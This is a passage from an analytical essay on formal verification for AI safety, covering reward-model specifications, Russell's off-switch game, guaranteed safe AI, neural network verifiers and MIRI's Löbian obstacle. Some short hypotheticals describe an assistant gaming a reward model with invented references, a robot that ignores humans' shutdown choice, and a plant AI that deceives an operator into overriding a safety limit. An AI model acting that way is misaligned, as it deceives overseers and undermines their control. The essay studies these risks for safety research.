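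This approach has become easier to use since then. According to Ladner and colleagues, the 2026 version of the competition's specification language can refer to several networks at once, which the old version could not.

For an assistant, the obvious candidate for g is a reward model, a network trained on people's comparisons of answers to predict which ones they prefer. Developers already use such models to train assistants without a written specification. Let r(q, a) be the reward model's score for answer a to question q. The requirement would be:

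for every question q, r(q, f(q)) ≥ c,

where c is the lowest acceptable score. This is a proper formula, so the claim that nobody can write any ψ at all for an assistant is too strong.

Every error in r carries over to the proof's guarantee. Suppose that the people who compared answers liked references but seldom looked them up. The reward model will then give high scores to confident answers with references, whether or not the references exist. An assistant that invents references could satisfy the formula on every question, and the proof would still be valid. In the terms of the 2025 essay, the proof would close the gap between f and r without narrowing the gap between r and people.

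High accuracy doesn't solve this. If a reward model matches people's judgments in 999 of 1,000 comparisons, that accuracy applies to answers like those in the test. Training the assistant until it satisfies the formula then pushes it towards whatever scores well, including answers that r overrates. Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data from f, and preferably with a different design, so that the two do not share systematic errors. This helps when the errors come from the data or the design, but not when the people who supply the judgments consistently make the same mistakes.

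Such a proof would still rule out the kind of failure that worried Christiano, in which the assistant behaves acceptably on all the usual questions but does something on a rare one that r itself would reject. It would also let researchers concentrate their checks on r, which could be slower and perhaps simpler than the assistant. But they would have to trust r on every input the theorem covers, and no reward model built so far warrants that trust.

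### What Russell means by "provably beneficial"

Stuart Russell proposes designing machines that do not need a specification of human intent. In a 2020 keynote reported by AI for Good, he said that we do not know how to define "good". In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he argues that people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly, and that it is a mistake to build machines that pursue a fixed objective. He argues that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour.

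The mathematical version is an assistance game, in which a person and a robot share a payoff that only the person knows. The robot starts with a probability distribution over possible payoffs and revises it as it watches the person act.

The best-known result concerns the off switch. Suppose a robot is considering an action whose value to the person is U, which the robot doesn't know. If it acts at once, the expected value is E[U], the average of U over the robot's uncertainty. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it announces its plan and leaves the switch to the person, who allows the action only when U is positive, the expected value is E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, leaving the switch to the person is at least as good as either alternative.

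For example, the robot might think the action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person prevents the bad outcome. A robot that was certain of U would gain nothing by waiting.

The result depends on the person making the right choice. If they choose wrongly with probability p, waiting is worth 6(1 − p) − 4p = 6 − 10p, which falls below 2 once p exceeds 0.4. A robot that thought people erred more often than that would expect to do better by ignoring them.

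"Provably beneficial" therefore refers to theorems of this kind. The requirement ψ is that the robot's behaviour has high value under the person's true payoff, whatever that is, so nobody has to write the payoff down. But φ must include an account of how behaviour reveals preferences. A robot that assumes people always act on their real preferences will conclude from a smoker's purchases that the smoker has no wish to quit. The theorem that the robot is never worse than useless also needs assumptions about its initial probabilities. If it starts out giving the true payoff a probability of zero, no amount of evidence will raise that probability.

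Russell says many questions remain open, including how a machine should weigh the interests of several people, what it should do when preferences change over time, and how to stop it from changing people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. His programme is a serious answer to the lack of a specification, but its proofs are about an idealised game. To apply them to a real system, someone would still have to show that the trained network plays the game as the theory requires.

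Dougherty criticised the programme on this point in 2021. In *Human Compatible*, Russell sketches the sort of theorem he would like to prove. It would state that a machine with certain components and learning algorithms will, with very high probability, behave in a way that is very close in value, for humans, to the best that any machine with the same capabilities could achieve. Dougherty objected that someone has to choose how high the probability must be and how close the value, and that the book does not explain how a team of programmers would get from the theory to correct software. He concluded that there was nothing in the programme for an expert in verification tools to do.

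### Dougherty's three cases

Dougherty also sorted the possible outcomes into three cases. In the first, formally specifiable safety, people eventually write down what makes an AI system safe, in mathematics or philosophy, and then find a version that a computer can work with. In the second, informally specifiable safety, they write it down but never find a usable computational version. He thought "intractable" might be a more accurate name for this case, since something that takes ten times the engineering effort is out of the question in practice. In the third, nonspecifiable safety, nobody ever writes it down.

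Verification tools apply directly only if safety is formally specifiable. Shah wrote in his newsletter summary of the post that no one seemed to expect it to be. In his view, even Russell's centre at Berkeley, whose mission is to build provably beneficial systems, had in mind proofs about an informal specification. Dougherty instead thought that Russell hoped for formally specifiable safety, but that the dangers Russell described belonged with nonspecifiable safety.

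Dougherty asked advocates of specification to describe a disaster that a proof against a particular specification would have prevented. If a disaster would come from one rare error in a system that otherwise does what people want, a precise implementation matters a great deal. But it might also come from the combined effect of many systems that pursue slightly wrong goals every day. Each system could then match its specification perfectly, and the outcome would be just as bad. People who expect this second kind of disaster have little reason to work on proofs, whatever they think of the tools.

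A weakness of the scheme is that it treats safety as one thing that people either can or cannot specify. Dougherty himself ended by recommending proofs about subproblems. For example, a city that runs its traffic with AI might want a proof that the lights are never all green at once, even if nobody can specify what it means to run the city well.

### Whether partial specifications are enough

The strongest reply to the whole argument comes from supporters of guaranteed safe AI, the proposal set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A later defence, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, denies that the safety specification has to capture human preferences. Instead, the specification can list the states that the system must not enter in each application. Designers can deal with how well the system does its job separately, by other means.

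The defence also describes a method that requires even less. An advanced controller, which nobody has to understand, runs the system, and a simple backup controller that engineers trust can take over. The verifier only has to check that the system stays in states from which the backup can still bring it to safety. For example, a car that travels at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If it is 75 metres from a wall, it will be 55 metres away after one more second at that speed and 35 metres away after two, which is too close. The backup therefore takes over after the first second and stops the car 15 metres from the wall. The advanced controller can be a neural network of any size, with any goal, because the argument doesn't depend on what that goal is.

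For machines like these, this answer refutes the claim that a proof needs a theory of human intent. In *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety*, Dougherty dismisses the idea of proving an AI "correct" and expects any specification of human values to be exploitable, but still recommends proofs about pure functions, which are programs whose only effect is to return a result.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model and a safety specification only move the problem, since someone must then show that the model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time asking directly which dangers they are worried about and why. Defenders of formal verification reply that most other approaches to AI safety have a similar gap between intentions and specifications, and that outsiders can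 at least inspect a written specification and object to it. That is a fair argument for writing specifications down, but people can do that without proving anything.

Partial specifications work when harm can come about only through a quantity that engineers can measure, such as distance, temperature or pressure, but much less well when it comes about through what people believe and decide. The defence concedes this for chatbots, because natural language is so open that specifying safety formally "seems intractable in this context". It recommends the approach for electrical grids and supply chains instead.

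Many real systems will have both kinds of risk. Suppose an AI system runs a chemical plant, and engineers have proved that it can never open a certain valve while the pressure is above a limit. The proof holds whatever the system is trying to do. But if a human operator can override this restriction and the system can send the operator messages, it may get the valve opened by giving a false reason. To rule that out, the engineers would need a specification of honesty.

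## The cost of proofs about large neural networks

Even when engineers can write down the property ψ, proving that a trained network satisfies it may take more computation than anyone has available. The difficulty already appears in a network with two units.

### How the cases multiply

Most research on neural network verification concerns networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU returns its input unchanged if the input is positive and returns 0 otherwise, so ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Take a network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and two such units:

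y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Suppose ψ is y ≤ 1. DeepMind's interval method bounds each unit separately. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so the method puts y between 0 and 2. The proof fails although ψ is true, because the method allows both units to equal 1 at once, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

Splitting the problem into cases fixes this. If x is zero or more, the first unit returns x and the second returns 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the first unit returns 0 and the second returns −x, so y = −x, which is also at most 1. The network computes the absolute value of x, and the same two-case argument proves the small Dafny program correct.

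Within a case, every unit is either on, passing its input through, or off, returning 0. The network then reduces to linear arithmetic, which computers handle quickly. But n units have 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, and each combination is a separate case. The two units in the example have four combinations, two of which occur only at x = 0 and can be dismissed at once. In general, though, a verifier has to work out which combinations are possible. Ten units have 1,024 combinations, and 300 units have about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

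Verifiers avoid much of the splitting by bounding each unit with straight lines instead of ranges. When x is between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. These two lines add up to 1, which proves y ≤ 1 without splitting into cases. The lines work here because they include how each unit depends on x.

Bounding each unit's output with a range or a pair of lines doesn't always give a tight enough result. Suppose a network has two identical units and computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is always 0, for x between −1 and 1. Ranges allow the result to be as high as 1, and the best pair of lines still allows 1/2. Treating negative and positive x as separate cases gives the right answer. Modern verifiers therefore try the lines first, and if the bound is too loose, they split one unit into its two cases and try again on each. The running time depends on how many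 units they have to split before the bounds are tight enough.

### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

No verifier can be fast on every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that deciding whether any input makes a ReLU network violate a simple requirement is NP-complete. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them, including thousands of scheduling and logic problems for which nobody has found one.

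The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle might require that at least one of three statements be true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) equals 1 when any of the three is true and 0 when all are false. Adding one such expression for each requirement gives a network whose output can equal the number of requirements only if some assignment of true and false meets them all. A verifier that could always determine quickly whether the output can reach that number could solve every such puzzle quickly. The yearly verification competition now uses networks of this kind to catch bugs in verifiers, because the organisers know the right answers in advance.

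This result is about the worst case, and real networks may be easier to verify. Katz and colleagues tested their solver, Reluplex, on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network took five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and chose between "clear of conflict" and four kinds of turn. The existing system used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about running it on certified aircraft hardware, while the networks together took less than 3 megabytes. Each network had about 13,000 parameters and 300 ReLUs, whereas earlier verifiers built for neural networks had handled only 10 to 20 hidden units.

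Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It starts from values that may break some of the ReLU rules and repairs the violations one at a time. It splits a unit into cases only after repairing that unit five times. This kept the number of cases far below 2³⁰⁰. For one property that held on 41 of the networks, Reluplex made about 1.5 million splits in total, or 37,000 per network.

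Run times varied widely. Katz and colleagues took just under 8 hours in total to prove, for 42 networks, that the system never reports "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. The property that needed 1.5 million splits, which concerns a distant and much slower aircraft, took about 110 hours to prove for 41 networks, and the solver ran out of time on the other four. One property of a single network took 50 hours, and another was never settled. General-purpose solvers did much worse. Z3, the solver that Dafny uses, failed to answer any of eight simple test questions within four hours each, while Reluplex answered each in under two minutes.

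These proofs also had a small gap. Exact arithmetic would have been too slow, so Reluplex used ordinary rounded arithmetic and checked from time to time that the rounding errors had stayed small. The researchers said the checks increased their confidence but did not guarantee that the results were sound.

The aircraft networks are unusually well suited to verification because their five inputs have clear physical meanings and an engineer can say what the advice should be for a whole region of inputs. Even so, Reluplex found that one requirement failed on 35 networks, and the developers then decided the behaviour was acceptable and the requirement too strict.

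### What verifiers could handle by 2026

Verifiers have improved much since then. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues allowed just under two minutes for each aircraft property, which had originally taken from seconds to days to check. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. The runner-up settled 3,108. Its two developers built it in two months by having an AI system, Claude Code, write the program. Skilled programming therefore seems to be less of a limit than it was.

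A success rate of 94 per cent sounds better than it is, because researchers choose tasks that a verifier has some hope of finishing. The teams propose the networks themselves, and most sets of tasks have to fit within six hours. The sizes of the networks say more about the distance to a modern language model:

| Network | Parameters | Requirement put to the verifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | about 13,000 | The advice is right throughout a stated region of the five inputs |
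| Two vision transformers | 68,000 and 76,000 | The label stays the same when each colour value changes by at most 1/255 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same when between one and all 150,528 pixel values change |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | None |

GPT-3, which is six years old, is about 13 million times the size of an aircraft network, 1,300 times the size of VGG-16 and more than 2 million times the size of the vision transformers.

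The difficulty of verifying a network can depend more on how many inputs vary than on how many parameters it has. The competition sets tasks on VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, but the easiest of those tasks change a single pixel. If one pixel changes slightly, many units stay on or off throughout, so the verifier never has to split them. The competition also includes image generators with between 500,000 and 68 million parameters, some built with transformers, but each takes only five numbers as input and the tasks let those numbers vary only a little.

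The α,β-CROWN team proposed the two vision transformers, which are closer in design to a language model, and had to simplify them considerably. A transformer multiplies computed quantities together and uses exponentials, so handling each unit's on and off cases separately no longer reduces it to linear arithmetic. The team used only two or three layers, few of the "attention heads" that let a transformer combine information from different places, and a substitute for one standard component. The networks label about 60 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly.

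Opinions differ on how far verification can scale. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that solvers and range-based methods still apply only to small networks, but suggests that progress with range-based methods will make it feasible to verify individual properties of models with billions of parameters. Some verification researchers have begun to target such models. Ladner and colleagues cite a September 2026 paper, *ZonoGPT*, on range-like methods for large GPT models. Dougherty wrote in 2025 that solver developers had scaled their tools decently on images but had not adapted them to transformers with anything near the seriousness required. The transformers in the competition so far support his assessment.

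### Training networks to be easier to verify

Christiano hoped that developers could keep proofs manageable by training models to be easier to verify and by proving only easy properties.

The aircraft networks show that a weaker property can be much faster to prove. Katz and colleagues checked whether one network's advice stayed the same when its inputs moved slightly from a chosen point. For one such point, the proof took 4 hours when each input could move by up to 0.1 and 6 seconds when each could move by up to 0.01. Over the smaller range, the network's outputs stay further from violating ψ, so loose bounds are enough for a proof.

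There is also good evidence that the difficulty of verification depends on how a network computes something as well as on what it computes. One set of tasks in the competition comes from a program called ReluSplitter, which rewrites a network into one that gives exactly the same outputs but is harder to verify. It replaces units that are always on or always off, within the range in question, with units that can be either. If people can make a network harder to verify without changing its behaviour, training might be able to make networks easier to verify.

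Training can make a network easier to verify, but it also makes the network less accurate. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with recent methods that reward a network for having provable bounds. When each colour value could change by up to 8/255, his best network for CIFAR-10 was provably right on 35 per cent of test images. It labelled 57 per cent of unaltered images correctly. In the eight years since DeepMind's result on the same test, better training and verifiers have raised the provable share by only a few percentage points, and accuracy on unaltered images is still far below that of networks trained without regard to proofs.

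In the same experiment, proofs were harder to obtain for a larger network. Kaulen compared a network with a wider version, using a smaller allowed change of 2/255. The wider network was slightly more accurate on unaltered images, scoring 85 per cent instead of 84. But α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 14 per cent of its test images, compared with 7 per cent for the narrower network, even with more than 15 minutes per image. The share of images with a proof fell from 66 to 60 per cent.

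This evidence counts against Christiano's hope but doesn't refute it. Resistance to every small change in an image may be a hard property, since ordinary training doesn't produce it at all. Christiano was thinking of easier properties, such as never doing anything catastrophic. Nobody can test whether such a property is easy for a capable model, in the sense that matters to a verifier, without first defining it precisely.

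### Text has no small neighbourhood

Language models would be hard to verify even if verifiers could handle their size, because they have too many possible inputs to check one by one. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. If the list has 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, possible texts of only 10 tokens. A computer that checked a billion billion of them per second would need more than 10²¹ years to check them all.

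That number is not the real obstacle, though. A small colour image from CIFAR-10 has 3,072 colour values. If each can move up to 8 steps in either direction, there are about 10³⁷⁸⁰ possible images. Verifiers can sometimes prove a claim about all of them because colour values are numbers on a scale, so a range or a line can cover all the images together. Requiring the same label for all these images also makes sense, since nobody can see the difference between them.

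Tokens have no such scale. Token 4,001 is not a slightly larger version of token 4,000, and changing one token can reverse a sentence's meaning. "The patient is now allergic to penicillin" differs from "The patient is not allergic to penicillin" by one letter, and an assistant that treated them alike would be dangerous. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a complete formal definition of robustness for text is an open problem because nobody has a mathematical model that adequately describes tokens and changes of meaning.

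One way around this is to list the changes that count as harmless, such as a few synonyms for each word. Three synonyms for each of 10 words produce about a million versions of a sentence, few enough for a computer to check one by one. Members of DeepMind's verification group applied their interval method to similar substitutions in 2019. Such a proof covers only the listed substitutions, so it doesn't apply when a user rephrases the whole sentence.

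The competition's only text tasks use a different workaround. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, called an embedding. The researchers who proposed the tasks took a sentence, such as a user asking whether they are talking to a robot, and made many variants by misspelling it, changing words and having a language model rephrase it. They then drew the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all the variants. The verifier must prove that a second network assigns every point in the box to the right class.

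This restores a numerical neighbourhood, but the theorem covers only the second network, which has 128 hidden units and about 4,000 parameters, and not the language model that produced the embeddings. The box may also exclude a new rephrasing or include a sentence with a different meaning. One suggested use for such verified networks is to screen the inputs to a larger system, which is reasonable but leaves the larger system's behaviour unproved.

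Generating text one token at a time also makes an assistant harder to verify. An image classifier runs once to return a label, whereas a language model runs 500 times to write a 500-token reply, and each run takes in the tokens chosen before it. A proof about the whole reply has to cover every sequence of tokens the model could choose.

### Using an understanding of the network

Most verifiers use a network's arithmetic but no information about why it works. A person who knew how the network solved its task might be able to skip most of the cases a verifier has to check. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on a very small transformer in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a network's parameters, what algorithm it has learned. Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded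 the project.

The network reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. It has one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 parameters. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting points, which on average gave the right answer for 99.92 per cent of possible inputs. They wanted to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy over all inputs, whereas most of the competition's image tasks concern the inputs close to a single image.

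They first worked out how the network finds the largest of the four numbers. The attention head gives each number a weight and copies mostly from those with the highest weights. The weight grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number goes up by one. If the input contains a 50 and a 40, the 50 gets more than 200,000 times the weight of the 40, and the output is 50. If the input is a 50 and three 49s, the 50 gets only about 53 per cent of the total weight. The order of the numbers makes almost no difference.

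The first part of each proof is a general argument that a certain calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any network of this design. The second part is the calculation itself, carried out on the particular network. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation, and they compared 102 ways of doing the calculation.

The longest proof is by brute force, which runs the network on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) inputs. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the network works, but it takes about 10¹⁴ operations.

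The second proof uses the fact that the output is built from a weighted average of what the head copies. If the network is right on simpler inputs made from the largest number, the last number and one of the others, such as 50, 20, 20, 7 and 50, 31, 31, 7, then it is also right on 50, 20, 31, 7. There are at most 64³ ways to choose the three numbers, or about 262,000, and accounting for their order adds little work. This proof takes about 34 million operations, roughly 4 million times fewer than brute force, and still guarantees 95 per cent accuracy on average.

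The other hundred proofs go further by using what the researchers had learned about the weights. Since numbers well below the largest get almost no weight, the proof checks them as a group, assuming that whichever of them appears does the most harm any of them could do. If the network would still be right, that one check covers the whole group. If not, the proof counts all of those inputs as errors, even though the network may get most of them right. One proof of this kind takes about 2 million operations, a sixteenth of the previous number, but guarantees only 70 per cent accuracy.

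Part of the loss comes from treating one quantity as two, as interval bounds do. Suppose a proof requires the minimum of −y + (y + z), where y is 0 or 10 and z lies between −1 and 1. The true minimum is −1. Minimizing each part separately gives −10 and −1, or −11 in total, because it uses y = 10 in the first part and y = 0 in the second. Someone who knows that the second part depends mostly on y can move that y into the first part before minimizing, which gives −1. Gross and colleagues used this trick in the 70 per cent proof. Without it, the calculation was about as long, but the guarantee fell to 35 per cent. Some other short proofs guaranteed almost nothing.

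Across the 102 methods, shorter proofs drew on more understanding of the network but gave weaker guarantees. Proofs of the same length gave better guarantees when that understanding was more accurate. For example, many of the short proofs treat the attention pattern as if it depended only on the size of each number, and they gave better guarantees in networks where this was closer to the truth. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs mainly as a way to judge explanations, since a wrong or vague explanation of a network won't produce a short proof with a good guarantee. This is useful for interpretability even if no one ever verifies a large model.

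### Errors that add up, and Dougherty's verdict

Noise was the main obstacle for Gross and colleagues. In one part of their network, the pattern "larger numbers get more weight" is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern, and the remainder looks random. The remainder is too small to do much harm. But this part of the network is a product of several tables of parameters, and the researchers wanted to save work by simplifying each table separately. A proof then has to allow for the worst way in which the small errors could combine. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

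This gets worse as networks grow. If 100 parts of a network each add an error of +1 or −1 at random, the total is typically around 10 in either direction, but the worst case is 100. A proof has to cover the worst case unless it includes a reason why the errors cancel, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason that a person could state. They could avoid the problem only by multiplying the tables out in full, which is the work they were trying to save.

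Dougherty wrote in 2025 that he considered the paper "approximately a negative result". He thought it had been the last chance to formally verify neural networks in time to matter, and that it had failed because the method required too much computation. The computation grew only slightly slower than cubically on a toy problem in a toy transformer, so he expected proofs about real models to be impractical. He regards attempts to prove things about the trained network itself as a nonstarter.

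His conclusion is probably right, but there are stronger reasons for it than the growth rate. The quantity cubed in the paper is the number of possible tokens, whereas Dougherty refers to the width of the model. With 50,000 tokens and four positions, the second proof would take about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations, which a modern graphics processor can do in seconds or minutes. The stronger reasons are that the proof relies on the network having a single layer, that people had to work out the network's algorithm by hand, and that the worst-case errors grow as more parts are combined. A large language model has dozens of layers, and nobody understands one nearly as well as Gross and colleagues understood their network. They also could not shorten the part of the proof about copying, partly, they thought, because they did not know how the network copies.

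The paper is weaker evidence about what would happen if interpretability improved a great deal. Its central finding is that understanding a model shortens proofs about it, and AI systems might one day provide much of that understanding. Gross and colleagues studied one simple task, using models that lacked several components of ordinary transformers, and they presented the work as a prototype.

### Heuristic arguments

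Gross and colleagues suggested relaxing the standard of proof to deal with the noise, so that an argument covers the typical case instead of the worst case. Christiano and two colleagues at ARC had proposed a general form of this idea in 2022, called heuristic arguments. A heuristic argument estimates a quantity from the structure of a system, on the presumption that two things are independent unless someone has found a connection between them.

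For the 100 random errors, this presumption gives a much more useful answer than the worst case. If the signs are independent, the chance that the errors total 40 or more in either direction is about 1 in 13,000. Independent errors usually cancel, so the cancellation needs no further explanation.

The two-unit network shows how such an estimate can go wrong and be corrected. Let x be equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, so that each unit has an average output of 1/4. Presuming that the units are independent gives an estimate of 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 for the average of their product. The true average is 0, because the units are never both on. Once someone points this out, the estimate changes to 0. Unlike a valid proof, which new facts cannot overturn, a heuristic argument is only as good as the connections people have noticed so far.

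This is a real concession for alignment, because the failures that worried Christiano are rare and may happen only when many parts of a model act together in an unusual situation. If nobody has noticed what links the parts, an estimate that presumes independence will put the probability of such a failure far too low. ARC's approach therefore depends on finding these links systematically, which in a large model may be about as hard as understanding the model. In return, the method does not have to rule out every conceivable combination of errors, a requirement that ruined the shortest proofs even for a network with 8,300 parameters.

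## Proofs about self-improving agents and why that work stopped

Developers use neural network verifiers to check a finished network. The 2015 agenda also included a different kind of proof, which an AI system would find itself, about the system that was going to replace it. Hardly anyone outside alignment research had a use for such proofs, and most of the work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley.

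Researchers wanted proof because small risks add up. If an AI system redesigns itself 1,000 times, and each redesign has a 0.1 per cent chance of spoiling its goals, the chance that at least one does so is about 63 per cent. An agent that accepted a successor only after proving it safe would avoid this build-up of risk, provided the assumptions behind the proofs were true.

To get such a proof, the agent has to reason about its successor in general terms, for example from the fact that the successor also acts only on proofs. It can't work out everything the successor will do. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares (2015) start from what they call the Vingean principle, that an agent able to predict a smarter successor in detail would already be as smart. Similarly, someone who could predict every move of a stronger chess player would play just as well.

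### An agent that acts on proofs

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, made the idea precise with a simple design. The agent has a default action, such as doing nothing, and a clever component, the suggester, that nobody fully trusts. The suggester may propose another action a, but it has to supply a proof, in some formal theory T, that

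expected utility of a ≥ expected utility of the default action.

The agent takes action a if the proof is valid and the default action otherwise. Anyone who believes T's theorems can conclude that the agent does at least as well as its default, however bad the suggester is. The trusted backup controller for a car similarly makes it unnecessary to understand the advanced controller.

Installing a successor is an action like any other. Suppose the successor has the same design as the agent and a default action at least as good as the agent's own. The agent would try to repeat the argument that convinced its designers: the successor either takes its default action or has a proof in T that another action is at least as good, and whatever T proves is true, so the successor does at least as well as its default.

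The agent can prove the first premise in T by inspecting the successor's code. The problem is the premise that whatever T proves is true. The designers could simply believe it, but the agent has to prove it using only T.

### Löb's theorem

The agent needs T to prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true", written □φ → φ. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T can prove this only when it can also prove φ itself.

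The argument uses a self-referential sentence ψ. Within T, ψ is equivalent to □ψ → φ, so it means "if T proves this sentence, then φ". Gödel's methods give such a sentence for any φ, as long as T includes basic arithmetic. Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ.

1. If T proves ψ, then T proves □ψ → φ, because the two are equivalent.
2. If T proves ψ, then T also proves □ψ, because checking a proof is a routine calculation.
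3. Together, these give a proof of φ. So if T proves ψ, it proves φ. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T proves □ψ → □φ.
4. By supposition, T proves □φ → φ. So T proves □ψ → φ.
5. That is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ, and by step 2 it proves □ψ.
6. From steps 4 and 5, T proves φ.

This holds for any φ. If φ is 0 = 1, a theory T that proves "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" also proves 0 = 1. T is then inconsistent, so it proves everything, including that every successor is safe. This case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, because proving that conditional amounts to T proving its own consistency. In the design above, an agent whose theory T proved "if T proves φ, then φ" for every φ could prove that every possible action is at least as good as its default.

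An agent that reasons in a theory T can fully trust a successor only if the successor reasons in a weaker theory. If the successor's theory could prove everything that T can, then T would prove its own consistency by proving the successor's, which a consistent T can't do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of MIRI described this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. Because of this obstacle, an agent that reasons in ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, can't use the designers' argument to approve even an exact copy of itself.

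Ordinary verification doesn't have this problem. The seL4 team relied on Isabelle's logic, but the kernel doesn't act on proofs, so nobody needed Isabelle to prove that its own logic was sound.

### Why the agent can't just assume it

Fallenstein and Soares use an example to show why it is dangerous for the designers to add the missing trust as an axiom. An agent's only goal is for a button to be pressed at some time. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice a moment later. It reasons that if it waits, it will next either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed anyway. It concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it waits. It reasons the same way at every later moment and never presses the button.

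This is called the procrastination paradox. An agent restricted to ZFC can't draw the inference, so it presses the button. A good solution must therefore let the agent approve harmless successors without letting it put off acting forever.

### Partial solutions

The simplest solution is a tower of theories. T₀ is ZFC, T₁ adds the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same about T₁, and so on. An agent that starts with T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the agent is down to ZFC and cannot approve another. The designers could start with T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ instead, but Soares thought that picking a big number did not address the underlying problem (*Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, 2016). He also reported that MIRI had tried giving the agent a modular structure, which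 Russell and colleagues had hoped would make proofs about agents manageable, but this did not get around Löb's theorem either.

Benja Fallenstein found a better solution in 2013, an infinite sequence of theories that prove only true things. Each theory can be used to show that what the next one proves is true, but only for claims that a computer could check for any given length of time, such as "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world". Such claims cover much of what a designer would want. Because the sequence never ends, an agent that uses it can approve an unlimited series of successors.

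These methods were hard to apply to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's earlier design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that doing so is better than continuing unchanged. The machine can't rule out that its own theory is inconsistent. If the theory is inconsistent, continuing unchanged might lead the machine to "prove" anything and happen upon the best possible action. So it can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better.

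Replacing proof with probability did not immediately help. Paul Christiano and others had designed a system that assigns probabilities to statements about its own beliefs, and Fallenstein showed that it runs into almost the same procrastination paradox. Limited computing power doesn't remove the problem either, because Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources. But he also used it to show that two different programs that can prove things about each other can cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma without being open to exploitation.

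MIRI's researchers also tried to build some of this into real software. Ramana Kumar, who had one of the 2015 grants, worked on making the proof assistant HOL reason about its own logic. Soares described the project in 2016 as "slow going", because HOL needed much work first. A reviewer of an earlier paper on the subject pointed out that the paper contained no worked example of a program that updates itself.

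According to an online note on open problems in the area, also called *Vingean Reflection*, the existing solutions were "by no means satisfactory", although they did solve the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. That made it harder to see what was still wrong with them, because the researchers had no third test case to show them where to go next.

### What MIRI wanted from the proofs

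MIRI's researchers said from early on that they did not expect advanced AI to consist of theorem provers. In 2014 Fallenstein and Soares called it unrealistic to assume that agents reason about their environment in formal logic, though they did expect self-improving systems to use logic when they needed very high confidence in a successor's code. MIRI's *New report* (2015) describes formal proof as the best available model of abstract reasoning, but calls it unlikely that real agents would rely on it entirely.

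Yudkowsky gave a similar account of the 2013 work in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. "Tiling" means that an agent's design repeats in its successors, like a tile across a floor. He used logic because it came with a lot of standard machinery, and he thought that stating one problem exactly would make it easier to point to deeper ones, such as the lack of any probabilistic version.

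In September 2016, Open Philanthropy was considering a grant to MIRI and had asked twelve anonymous reviewers to assess three of MIRI's papers. In his reply, the clearest statement of the work's purpose, Soares wrote that building practical AI out of such theorem provers was "in no way the goal". He wanted to understand good reasoning better and to encourage verification researchers to develop tools for systems that change. He largely agreed with a reviewer who thought people would probably be unable to prove strong claims about the AI systems they build. Yudkowsky, whose comments Soares attached, took a difficult proof as a sign that MIRI was still confused about the subject, because he expected the techniques that end up in real systems to be fundamentally simple.

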